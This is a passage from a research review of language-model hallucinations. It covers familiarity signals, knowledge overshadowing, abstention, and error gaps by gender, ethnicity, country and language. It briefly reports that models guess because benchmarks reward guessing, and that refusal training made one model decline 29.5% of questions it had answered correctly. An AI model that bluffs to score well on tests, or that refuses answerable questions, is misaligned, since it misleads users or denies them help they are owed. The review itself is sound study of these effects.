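*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experiments on the relationship. Miao and Kearns trained thousands of simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film facts from IMDb. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The slope is only about a half, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then fine-tuned four small language models on made-up biographies, and again found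 fewer false statements when fewer of the biographies appeared only once.

They also tried to make the models overconfident about some of the biographies by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This cut false statements by about 40% in one model, T5-Small, but increased them in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples early instead reduced false statements in the GPT-2 models by 8–10%.

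Even the larger reduction would do little for obscure people. Miao and Kearns measured it on text that the models generated freely, and they think it occurred because the models became more likely to state facts they had learned well. A model can lower its error rate by writing about people it has learned more about, but not when a user asks about a particular person.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models guess instead of abstaining because the tests developers compete on reward guessing. If a model guesses 365 birthdays it doesn't know, it will get about one right and 364 wrong. A test that counts only right answers will still rank it above a model that declined every question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews give no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes penalizing wrong answers, as Wei and colleagues also suggest, and stating in each question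 how confident the model should be before it answers. For a penalty of nine points, that threshold is 90%. The scoring argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks.

### The "can't answer" signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some models do decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, does this. They built a substitute for part of the model from 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one concept, and mapped which features activated or suppressed others on a given prompt. They then checked the map by turning features up or down in the original model.

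One of their test names was Michael Batkin, which was unfamiliar to the model. When they gave the model the start of a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, without the usual chat formatting, it continued with a guess, "pickleball", as a base model does. When they asked the same thing as a chat question, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

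A group of "can't answer" features caused the refusal. The chat format activates them, so they are on by default for any question. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further, and these name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. Features related to sports pushed the model to name a sport, but the push to decline was stronger.

The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

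When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they held back the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the known-answer features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model declined without any intervention.

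These experiments show that the features affect the answer, but the account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes.

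### Whether half-known people fare worse than unknown ones

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that Claude can wrongly attempt an answer when it recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. If so, the rate of false answers should peak somewhere in the middle of the popularity range. The model would decline questions about a name it didn't recognize and answer correctly about a film star. It would also try to answer questions about a local councillor named in a dozen news stories, because the name was familiar, but it would know too little to get them right.

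The Karpathy example only weakly supports this, because the model had plenty of information about him and was missing one kind of fact. The study includes no one for whom the model had only a name, and two researchers are too few to establish a curve.

Other researchers have confirmed the more basic claim that models carry a familiarity signal that influences refusals. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal directions that indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, adjusted a single familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B while asking about Polish people and places. Turning it down raised refusals on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and turning it up cut refusals on unknown ones from 73% to zero.

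Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the twelve models in that study that declined questions without being told to. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, an earlier paper by the same researcher (Brzezinka, 2026), tested four Polish models on 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Measurements taken inside the models before they began to answer separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. Yet in 2,520 answers, the models declined only twice and hedged once. They had the information needed to abstain, but their training had not taught them to use it to decline.

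The prediction about half-known people can only hold for models that sometimes abstain. A model that always answers has no refusal to switch off, so it should make more errors the less it knows about a person. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, a 2026 study of which names models recognize, reports that refusals were most common for the least recognized groups of people, but that some models never refused and always wrote a confident biography.

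Evidence on moderately familiar names is limited and mixed. *HalluLens* (2025) asked models about things that do not exist, and its results for different places are consistent with models fabricating most often about moderately familiar ones. Models could detect that they lacked information about rarely mentioned places, and they had enough information about frequently mentioned ones to detect that the thing did not exist. But *PhantomBench* found that models treat invented concepts much as they treat rare real ones. If slight familiarity were enough to stop models from refusing, they should have fabricated noticeably more about the rare real concepts.

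Brzezinka's results for Gemma-4-12B are also mixed. The model declined to describe seven of the famous athletes, and most of those seven had a weaker familiarity signal, as Anthropic's account predicts. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the signal's strength did not reliably predict which ones the model would decline to describe. With 42 names in each group, Brzezinka could have missed a modest effect.

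The same study suggests that half-recognition may be most common for people outside the cultures that dominate a model's training text. In the Polish Bielik models, the familiarity signal rose steadily with an entity's Wikipedia page views. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which have no special Polish training, the signal distinguished real names from invented ones but hardly distinguished celebrities from obscure people. Further training on Polish text strengthened the signal's link with popularity in two other models. Without that link, the signal may indicate that a name is real but not how little the model has learned about the person, which could lead the model to invent facts instead of abstaining. Nobody has yet measured errors per question across the whole range, from invented names to famous ones, in a model that regularly abstains.

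Whether a model declines also depends on the kind of fact the user asks for. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about 15 kinds of fact for invented subjects. Some kinds of fact are "linear", meaning that a model can get from any subject to an answer by roughly the same simple calculation, which will also return an answer for a subject that doesn't exist. The more linear the kind of fact, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

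### Better-known answers in place of the right one

When a model invents an answer, it may give a famous name or place. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* with questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured each answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one about 40–70% of the time, depending on the type of question. In 20–40% of errors, its answer appeared with the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the correct answer did, as when it gave a film's producer instead of its director.

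The lower end of the first range is not evidence of a pull towards fame. If a model answered each question with the correct answer to a different question, chosen at random, its answer would be more popular than the right one about half the time. The medians for the questions that ChatGPT got wrong show how much the subjects differ:

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
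| Popularity of the correct answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Popularity of ChatGPT's answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers, as a share of wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

For birthplaces, ChatGPT defaulted to a small set of well-known cities. For films, its typical wrong answer was a director much more obscure than the real one. Accuracy was lowest for birthplaces, and Ni and colleagues suggest that models give famous answers more often when they know less about a field. Three subjects are too few to confirm this, and they differ in other ways. For example, a model has fewer big cities than plausible directors to choose from.

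A model's confidence in a wrong answer seems to depend more on the answer's association with the subject than on the answer's fame. When ChatGPT gave wrong answers about films and songs, its confidence rose with the number of articles that mentioned both the subject and the answer. After controlling for popularity, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but close to zero for birthplaces. The correlation between ChatGPT's confidence and the popularity of the wrong answer itself was zero or slightly negative. Several of the open models, however, were more confident in popular wrong answers, and the larger Qwen2.5 models were no better in this respect than the smaller ones.

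In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous, the opposite of a pull towards fame. A likely reason is that a model has learned enough about a famous scientist to rule them out. An open question gives it no such candidate to check, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that models do tend to substitute a better-known name, but unevenly, and most strongly where they have learned little and there are few plausible answers.

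### Knowledge overshadowing

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain more exactly how common knowledge displaces rare knowledge. Their opening example is a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model associates "North Korea" so strongly with Kim that "singer" has too little influence on the answer.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments use pairs of statements that share some words and differ in others. For example, "Happy New Year" is far more common than "Happy Groundhog Day", and it overshadows the rarer phrase when a model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". They measure this with a relative hallucination rate, R, which is the probability of the common ending after the rare prompt divided by its probability after the common prompt. If a model writes "Year" after "Happy Groundhog" 45% of the time and after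 "Happy New" 90% of the time, R is 0.5.

They trained models on artificial text, changed one variable at a time, and found that R rose with the logarithm of each:

- **R = α log(P/P<sub>c</sub>)**, where P is relative popularity, the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- **R = β log(L/L<sub>c</sub>)**, where L is relative length, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that makes it distinctive. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one word in seven points to a singer, so L is 7.
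- **R = γ log(S/S<sub>c</sub>)**, where S is the size of the model.

The other symbols are constants. Because the relationship is logarithmic, doubling the relative popularity from 5:1 to 10:1 raises R by as much as doubling it from 50:1 to 100:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, since a logarithm can grow without limit but a probability cannot exceed 1.

For obscure people, it matters that P is a ratio. Fifty articles about a person may be enough for a model to learn who they are, but if a namesake in the same profession has 5,000, the ratio is 100 to 1. The length term adds to the problem when a question identifies the obscure person by a single word, such as a middle name or a town. A user could reduce this effect by adding more detail to the question.

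Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, but Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models answer more questions about rare subjects correctly. The overshadowing experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters and strings of randomly chosen tokens, so they isolate the effect of frequency well but provide little evidence of how large that effect is in a current chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned models on made-up facts in ordinary language. When they generated text with a method that gives more weight to the overshadowed words, accuracy improved by 27.9% on their own test. That suggests the rare information was often in the model but was overridden by something more common.

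### Errors tied to the subject and errors detached from it

Some false answers draw on real information about the person, and others do not depend on who the person is. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated the two kinds in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They had each model complete 12,293 factual sentences taken from Wikidata. For every wrong answer, they blocked the model's access to the subject's name while it was producing the answer and measured how much its predictions changed.

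If the predictions changed by more than the average for correct answers, they called the error an **associated hallucination**. Their example is the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong ties to. If the predictions changed by less than that, they called the error an **unassociated hallucination**. A model that gives Portland as the birthplace of an unknown Brenda Johnston might give much the same answer for any name.

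The mix of answers from LLaMA-3-8B depended heavily on the subject's Wikipedia page views:

| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

These percentages are shares of all answers. Among errors alone, about 99% were unassociated for the least popular subjects and 71% for the most popular, so unassociated errors were the main kind even for famous subjects. The split depends on the researchers' cutoff, the average for correct answers, which is strict because some correct answers also fall below it. The models had to complete a sentence, which gave them little opportunity to abstain, so the 94% does not estimate how often a chatbot would invent facts about obscure people.

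Unassociated errors are easier to detect than associated ones. Cheang and colleagues tested several ways of telling LLaMA's errors from its correct answers, using either its internal activity or simple measures such as the probability it gave to the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.86–0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.48–0.69 for associated ones. The subject's page views alone scored 0.87 and 0.48. The model's internal activity looks different from recall when it invents a birthplace for an obscure person, but when it places Obama's birth in Chicago, it appears to use the same process that produces correct answers about him. In Brzezinka's work on the Polish models, the signals that separated famous athletes from invented ones were likewise much worse at separating true answers about famous athletes from false ones, such as a world championship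 that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

Training a model to decline questions gives similar results. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. Training on associated errors instead raised the 28% figure only to 33%. Inventions about the most obscure people are thus among the easier errors to prevent. However, the training also made the model decline 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

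The errors that survive such training are likely to be those based on true associations. They matter most for people with a modest public record, whom a model has learned to associate with a town, an employer or a court case without learning how they were connected to it. For example, a model could describe a reporter whose name appears mainly in crime stories as the criminal. Neither a familiarity signal nor a popularity count is a good safeguard against these errors, because the name does appear in the training data, next to the words that make up the false statement.

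## Women, ethnic groups and countries: whether identity matters once fame is counted

Models make more errors about subjects with little text, and less has been written about some groups than others. A model could therefore make more errors about women than about men even if gender itself has no effect. Suppose a model wrongly answers 20% of questions about people who appear on many web pages and 50% of questions about people who appear on few, whatever their gender. If 40% of the men in a test appear on many pages and only 20% of the women do, the model will wrongly answer 38% of the questions about men and 44% of those about women.

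### Three explanations for a gap

In that example, the gap comes from frequency alone, so it would disappear if a researcher compared men and women with the same number of pages.

A gap could also come from an added group effect, where the model makes more errors about one group even when the amount of text is the same. Shared names could cause this. Ming, Shi and Hu (2026), in *NameBERT*, collected the names of 1.34 million academic authors to train a program that guesses nationality. About 17,000 of the names appeared in more than one country, and roughly 45% of those were Chinese. "Y. Wang" appeared in 14 countries. The overshadowing that Zhang and colleagues describe would disadvantage people with such common names.

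The third possibility is flawed reference data: the model may be right about someone while the source used to check it is thin or wrong. *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (2022) discusses how the number and length of Wikipedia biographies differ between groups of women, and adds that many articles about women say a lot about men, such as their husbands' careers. Such an article would confirm fewer true statements about the woman's own work.

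### Laureates, Oscar winners and start-up founders

Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, on questions whose answer is a person's name. They asked who won the Nobel Prize in a given subject and year, who won the Oscar for best actor or best actress, and who founded each of the start-ups on a Forbes list. They asked every question five times at each of three levels of randomness. A "miss" was either a wrong name or a refusal to give one. These are the miss rates at the lowest level of randomness:

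| | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates | 24% | 35% | 2% | 4% |
| Oscar winners | 38% | 29% | 3% | 2% |
| Start-up founders | 94% | 95% | 61% | 66% |

GPT-3.5 did better on women among the laureates and on men among the actors. In both cases, the group it did better on was also more famous. The women laureates had on average 260% more Google search results than the men, and the actresses had 17% fewer than the actors.

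Frequency alone could explain the directions of the gaps, but it explains their sizes less well. GPT-3.5's 11-point advantage for women laureates went with 3.6 times as many search results, or about 6 points for each doubling. At that rate, the actresses, with 17% fewer results than the actors, should have been less than 2 points behind, but they were 8 points behind. This calculation is crude because a few very famous laureates, such as Marie Curie, can raise an average a lot, and fame may not have the same effect for both prizes. Still, fame as measured here doesn't obviously account for the whole gap between actresses and actors.

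GPT-4 nearly closed both gaps. The remaining Oscar gap may come from a single question. GPT-4 usually declined to name the best actress of 2022, an award made after its training data ended, but almost always named that year's best actor. One award out of roughly 95 accounts for about a percentage point, slightly more than the difference between the two miss rates.

A gap between groups can show up only where a model knows some of the answers and not others. GPT-4 knew nearly all the prizewinners and GPT-3.5 knew almost none of the founders, so neither had much room to do better on one gender. GPT-4's answers about founders are therefore the most informative part of the study. It missed slightly more of the men, but it also declined more often when the founder was a man and gave a wrong name more often when the founder was a woman. In other words, it knew a little more about the women's companies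 and also said more false things about them. (It declined more often than it invented for both genders.)

Frequency alone could produce that combination. If the women's companies were slightly more familiar to GPT-4, it would have answered more questions about them, with some of the additional answers right and others wrong. Anthropic's experiments on Claude suggest how this might work, since familiar names switched off its tendency to decline to answer. But Rhue and colleagues counted search results only for the prizewinners, so nobody can check whether the women's companies were better known.

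Gender also affected which names the models gave. About a third of the names GPT-4 gave for women's companies were male, while only 5% of those it gave for men's companies were female. Some of those men may be real co-founders. In law and policy, though, women were more than half of the founders on the list but only about a fifth of the names either model gave. The models seem to have defaulted to men when unsure, which leaves women without credit for their own companies.

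The Nobel answers showed the opposite pattern. Women are about 5% of laureates but made up about 15% of the wrong names GPT-4 gave. In physics, the excess came entirely from one wrong answer, Marie Curie. That looks more like a pull towards a famous name than a tendency to favour women.

Another experiment removed differences in fame by giving the model the facts. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) compared reference letters that models wrote for male and female candidates from the same biographical information. In ChatGPT's letters for men, the sentences that the biography didn't support were more formal and more positive than the letter as a whole. In its letters for women, the unsupported sentences were less "agentic", meaning that they less often described the candidate as a leader or achiever. This is good evidence that a person's gender can change what a model invents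 about them. However, the comparison measured the tone of the inventions rather than their number, so it doesn't show whether models invent more about men or women.

### Names from different ethnic groups

Ming and colleagues also used their program to look for ethnic differences in SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. They took the 1,041 questions whose answer is a person's name and sorted the names into 12 ethnic groups. GPT-4o answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 38–40% on the full test. Its accuracy varied substantially between the groups and was not highest for English names, the largest group.

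Ming and colleagues conclude that a group's frequency does not by itself explain the differences. But they measured frequency by counting the questions with an answer from that group, not by how well known the people are. SimpleQA's English names might belong to more obscure people than its Japanese or Italian names. If so, obscurity alone would predict the low score for English names.

Some of the variation may also be chance. The 12 groups average 87 questions each, which gives an accuracy of 34% a margin of error of about 10 points. Most groups must be smaller than the average, and so have wider margins, because the English group is so large. The program also puts about one name in five in the wrong group, which makes any real differences harder to detect.

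The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o, when it gets a name wrong, tends to give one from a more dominant group, such as an English name instead of a Japanese one. The mix of groups was roughly the same among its wrong answers as among the correct answers. If the model had mostly substituted English names for others, English names would have been over-represented among the errors. The totals can't rule out swaps in both directions, though, because a Japanese name replaced by an English one cancels out an English name replaced by a Japanese one.

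Researchers' methods for assigning people to groups can be less reliable for some groups. Ming and colleagues took each academic's country from their university and asked GPT-4o whether the name was plausible for that country. It rated about 95% of the names as plausible for East Asian countries but only about 60% for African ones. More of the African labels may have been wrong, or GPT-4o may recognize fewer African names. Either way, a study that relies on such labels would be least trustworthy for African subjects.

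### Country statistics

Countries are easier to compare than people because the same question can apply to all of them. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 statistics that the World Bank publishes, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. Each statistic covered about 200 countries, for a total of 2,225 questions per model. They scored each answer by its absolute relative error:

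error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here, a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure averaged over three years. If the true figure is 100, answers of 50 and 200 both have an error of 0.5.

| Countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

The error for sub-Saharan Africa was about 1.5 times that for North America. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income and the 15 with the highest were all low-income. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions.

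Frequency alone does not easily explain one result. Models should do better on large countries because people write more about them, but a country's error correlated only weakly with its population (−0.14) and the size of its economy (−0.19). It correlated more strongly with economic output per worker (−0.40). Moayeri and colleagues suspect that training data plays a large part, but they leave the cause open because the World Bank publishes figures for every country and many models have probably seen them.

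As with Kandpal and colleagues' trivia questions, accuracy may depend on how often the country and the statistic appear together. Newspapers may repeat a small rich country's unemployment rate every month, while a large poor country's rate appears in few places besides the World Bank's tables. No one has counted these pairings for WorldBench's questions.

Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because the same absolute error produces a larger relative error when the numbers are small. If a country emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 9, the relative error is 0.1. If a country emits 0.2 tonnes and the model answers 1.2, the answer is also off by one tonne, but the relative error is 0.83. Poor countries emit far less per person than rich ones, and emissions were among the statistics with the largest gaps. For access to electricity, a model can score perfectly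 on most rich countries by always answering 100%. The scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since errors rose as income fell for almost all of the statistics, and poor countries sometimes have the larger number, as with maternal mortality.

Moayeri and colleagues told the models to reply with only a number and excluded the 11% of responses from which they could not extract one. Their results therefore measure only how far off the models were when they answered. If the models declined to answer more often for poor countries, the gap in false answers per question would be smaller than the gap in the table.

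When one of the models, made by Cohere, could search the web, the difference between its best and worst income groups shrank from 0.15 to 0.02. This suggests that figures for poor countries are not inherently harder to report.

### Newer tests that disagree about Africa

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) likewise found that models judged statements from the Global South less accurately than those from the Global North. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked 34 models 9,045 questions that each require a list of three to ten items, such as the films that won a certain award between two dates. Across model families and sizes, models did best on South American, North American and European subjects and worst on African and Asian ones.

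ListQA's regional results rest on much less data than its overall scores. About 78% of the questions concern the United States. South Africa and Egypt account for 240 of the roughly 285 questions about African countries, while Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, has three. Because all the questions are in English, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran warn that the regional gaps reflect both what models know about a region and how much English text covers it. The score also penalizes missing items much as it penalizes invented ones, so a low score for Africa could mean more false statements or just shorter lists.

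ListQA's high scores for South America seem to conflict with other evidence. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which South American sources supplied less than 0.2% of the data on average, and a benchmark on which models recalled events in the United States much better than events in Brazil. The audit counted data by where it came from, so it left out what people elsewhere write about South America. ListQA also has only about 180 questions on the continent, two-thirds of them about Brazil, and its writers looked for popular topics, so its South American subjects may simply be famous.

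In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) found the opposite pattern for Africa. They gave eight open models the time in one city and asked for the time in another, using 289 cities in 217 countries and territories. The best model, Llama3-70B, answered 56% of the questions correctly. It did best on African countries, did well on South America and the area around Russia, and did much worse on North America and Oceania. They found no clear pattern by income or population.

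Accuracy did depend on how familiar the place names were. Holtermann and colleagues measured familiarity by how predictable the sentence "I live in" followed by the city and country was to each model. On questions about time, including a harder version that also required adding hours, Llama3-70B's accuracy fell from 54% for pairs of fairly familiar places to 30% for pairs of the least familiar ones. This is consistent with an effect of frequency alone. It also suggests that continent is a poor measure of obscurity, since Nairobi may be more familiar to a model than a small town in Canada.

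The questions about Africa may also have been easier. The researchers examined 200 wrong answers to the harder version, and a quarter of the errors came from mishandling daylight saving time, which few African countries use. Most African countries also have a single time zone, so the country is enough to determine a city's time zone. WorldBench's scoring may have the opposite effect and make results for poor countries look worse.

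A third study, *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026), measures refusals but not errors. Jason Hung asked Llama-3 8B for eight statistics about AI, such as the number of patents granted, in each of 213 countries. In 44% of its responses the model reported having no data, and in 11% it gave a number or fact, but Hung did not check whether the answers in that 11% were right. He asked for figures from 2025, the year after the model's release, so declining was the best response it could give.

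Hung reports that refusals were concentrated in poorer regions, and 10 of the 30 countries with the most refusals are in sub-Saharan Africa. But that region has nearly a quarter of the world's countries, so chance alone would put about seven of its countries on the list. With only eight questions per country, the rankings are also unstable. Angola is among the 30 countries with the most refusals and also among the 20 with the most answers.

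### Legal questions in three rich cities

Gaps between places also appear where people are unlikely to suspect prejudice. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems that people had posted on Reddit, removed any sign of their location, and asked three models about each one as if it had happened in Los Angeles, in London and in Sydney. The models had to cite a law and summarize it. Two lawyers then looked up each law and compared it with the summary.

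GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong summary or reference in 45% of responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The rates for major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%. All three cities are rich and English-speaking, so a similar gap between, say, Chicago and Lagos would not by itself show that a model treats Africans differently.

The Sydney results are especially useful because the place stays the same while the amount of text about each law probably varies. The models were wrong in 39% of the responses that cited Australia's Fair Work Act, which covers employment across the country, and in all 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in the state of New South Wales. The topic accounts for some of the difference, since housing questions had the highest error rates overall. But on employment questions, where a national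 law applies, the models did about as well for Sydney (41% wrong) as for Los Angeles (43%), even though Sydney lagged by 16 points overall.

Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions have more text about their laws. London is a partial exception, because the models did worse on English law than on California's even though English law covers more people. One possible reason is that the relevant English law is spread over more statutes, so each may have less written about it. The models cited 78 different laws for London and 37 for Los Angeles, but the study did not count training documents, so this explanation is a guess.

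### A comparison that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to compare models' factual errors about real people from different groups while holding their popularity fixed. The existing results fit an explanation based on frequency alone fairly well, but they don't rule out an added group effect or flawed reference data.

A better test would pair people who differ in gender or ethnicity but share an occupation, a country and a period. The two people would also need the same number of training documents that mention both the person and the fact being tested. Matching the number of documents about each person is not enough if articles about the woman discuss her husband's career and articles about the man discuss his own. Researchers can count the documents that mention both person and fact for OLMo, whereas Wikipedia page views are too unreliable for matching obscure people.

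The researchers would then ask the same questions about both people and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, since GPT-4's results for founders would have been misleading without that split. They would score the answers twice, first against Wikipedia and then against independent records such as university archives or court files. Each explanation predicts a different result:

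| Explanation | Gap before matching | Gap after matching, checked against Wikipedia | Gap after matching, checked against independent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | Yes | No | No |
| Added group effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flawed reference data | Yes | Yes | No |

The test would need about 1,500 questions for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 40% and 45%. It would need more if researchers asked several questions about each person. Ming and colleagues had 1,041 questions across all 12 of their groups combined.

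A training experiment would show the cause more clearly. Researchers could train models on made-up biographies, as Miao and Kearns did, but make the biographies identical except for names and pronouns and repeat each one equally often. If the model then made more errors about people with women's names or Nigerian names, the number of biographies could not be the reason. The cause would have to be the names themselves or something the model already associated with them.

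Even if matching removed the whole gap, that would not make the errors fair. A scientist may have few pages about her because journalists and Wikipedia editors overlooked women in her field, and matching her with an equally obscure man leaves that neglect out of the comparison. Developers need the matched gap to decide what to fix, because it shows whether the model adds a disadvantage of its own. The unmatched gap measures how much more often the model is wrong about women as they appear in the record, which is closer to what the women themselves experience.

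None of the experiments above measured errors about religious minorities, LGBTQ people or disabled people, and results for gender or nationality may not carry over to them. Rhue and colleagues inferred the founders' gender from first names and American birth records, which cannot identify transgender people. The kind of coverage may matter as much as the amount. *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* notes that celebrities who are women, transgender or from another marginalized group are far more likely to have news articles about intimate details such as plastic surgery. A model trained on that coverage could associate a transgender actor more strongly with medical procedures than with films, and a study that matched people only by number of articles would miss this.

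## The same questions in different languages

A model might make more errors when someone asks it a question in Assamese, or it might make more errors about Assam, the Indian state where most Assamese speakers live. *Better To Ask in English?* (2025), which measured factual accuracy in English and Indian languages, includes a map of India that shades each state by accuracy. The figure for Assam is the accuracy of answers in Assamese, and the figure for Kerala is the accuracy of answers in Malayalam, so the map does not show how often models are right about each state.

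The two problems affect different people. An Assamese speaker who asks about Albert Einstein is affected only by how well the model handles Assamese. If a London employer asks in English about a job applicant from Assam, the applicant is affected only by what the model knows about people from Assam.

### Separating the language from the subject

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, separated the two effects by varying both the language and the country. They wrote 100 questions about official statistics, such as a country's fertility rate, and asked each one about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked every version in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. These are the average shares of correct answers from eight models in English and in Yorùbá, the language with the lowest scores:

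| | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 49% | 20% |
| Yorùbá | 27% | 28% | 11% |

In English, the models' accuracy was 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the other two countries. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 24 points on the American questions but only 9 points on the Nigerian ones, where accuracy in English was already down at 20%. In proportion, the switch reduced correct answers about each country by a little under half, and asking about Nigeria instead of the United States reduced them by about 60% in either language. Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the 9-point drop that missing knowledge matters much more than language, but both effects are large. They also compound, so someone asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá got about a fifth as many correct answers as someone asking about the United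 States in English.

Stronger models have narrowed the gap between languages more than the gap between subjects. On the Nigerian questions, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 lost 14–34% of their correct answers when the language changed from English to Yorùbá, while Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 67–88%. But none of the eight models answered more than 31% of the Nigerian questions correctly in any language, while the three strongest scored 66–79% on the British and American ones.

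The knowledge gap may be narrower than it looks. The answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from a single survey report, so a model that had not learned that report would fail most of the test. Afolabi and colleagues also wrote English questions about all 54 African countries. The best model they tested correctly answered 96% of the questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. This probably explains why an earlier test of everyday culture in 15 African languages, Afri-MCQA, found that language was the bigger obstacle. Models know a lot about everyday culture, so changing the language can lower their scores more.

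In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked the questions in the Nigerian languages but requested the answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in each language. The same models gave almost twice as many correct answers when the question itself was in English. These results suggest that models can write the answer in Yorùbá but often fail to retrieve a stored fact when the question is in Yorùbá. The researchers' inference that a model does not know a fact if it fails on the question in Yorùbá is therefore too strong.

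Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, Texas. It gave the right answer, Mertzon, in English and German, but answered "Albemarle" in Hindi and "Harbor Beach" in Bengali. Across four open models, accuracy on questions about capitals averaged 77% in English, about 64% in German and about 26% in Urdu. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which required the answer to contain the reference spelling, because a Texan town can have several spellings in Urdu script. But when the researchers checked a sample by hand, the scoring was right more than 88% of the time in the languages other than English, so spelling can't explain most of the drop.

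Training a model to write a language well does not necessarily fix this. N-ATLaS, a small model adapted to Nigerian languages, was trained on about 200,000 examples in Igbo, and human raters in its developers' evaluation scored its Igbo above its Yorùbá. On NaijaFacts, it answered 15% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English, 8% in Yorùbá and 6% in Igbo.

### When the local language works better

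For some facts, the local language may be the best one to ask in, because most of what has been written about them is in that language. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions from exams in 91 languages and GPT-5.5's English translations of them. They sorted the questions by how much the answer depends on the region. "Region-agnostic" questions, such as mathematics or physics questions, have the same answer everywhere. "Region-embedded" questions are about things documented mainly in local sources, such as folk practices, traditional instruments and local historical figures.

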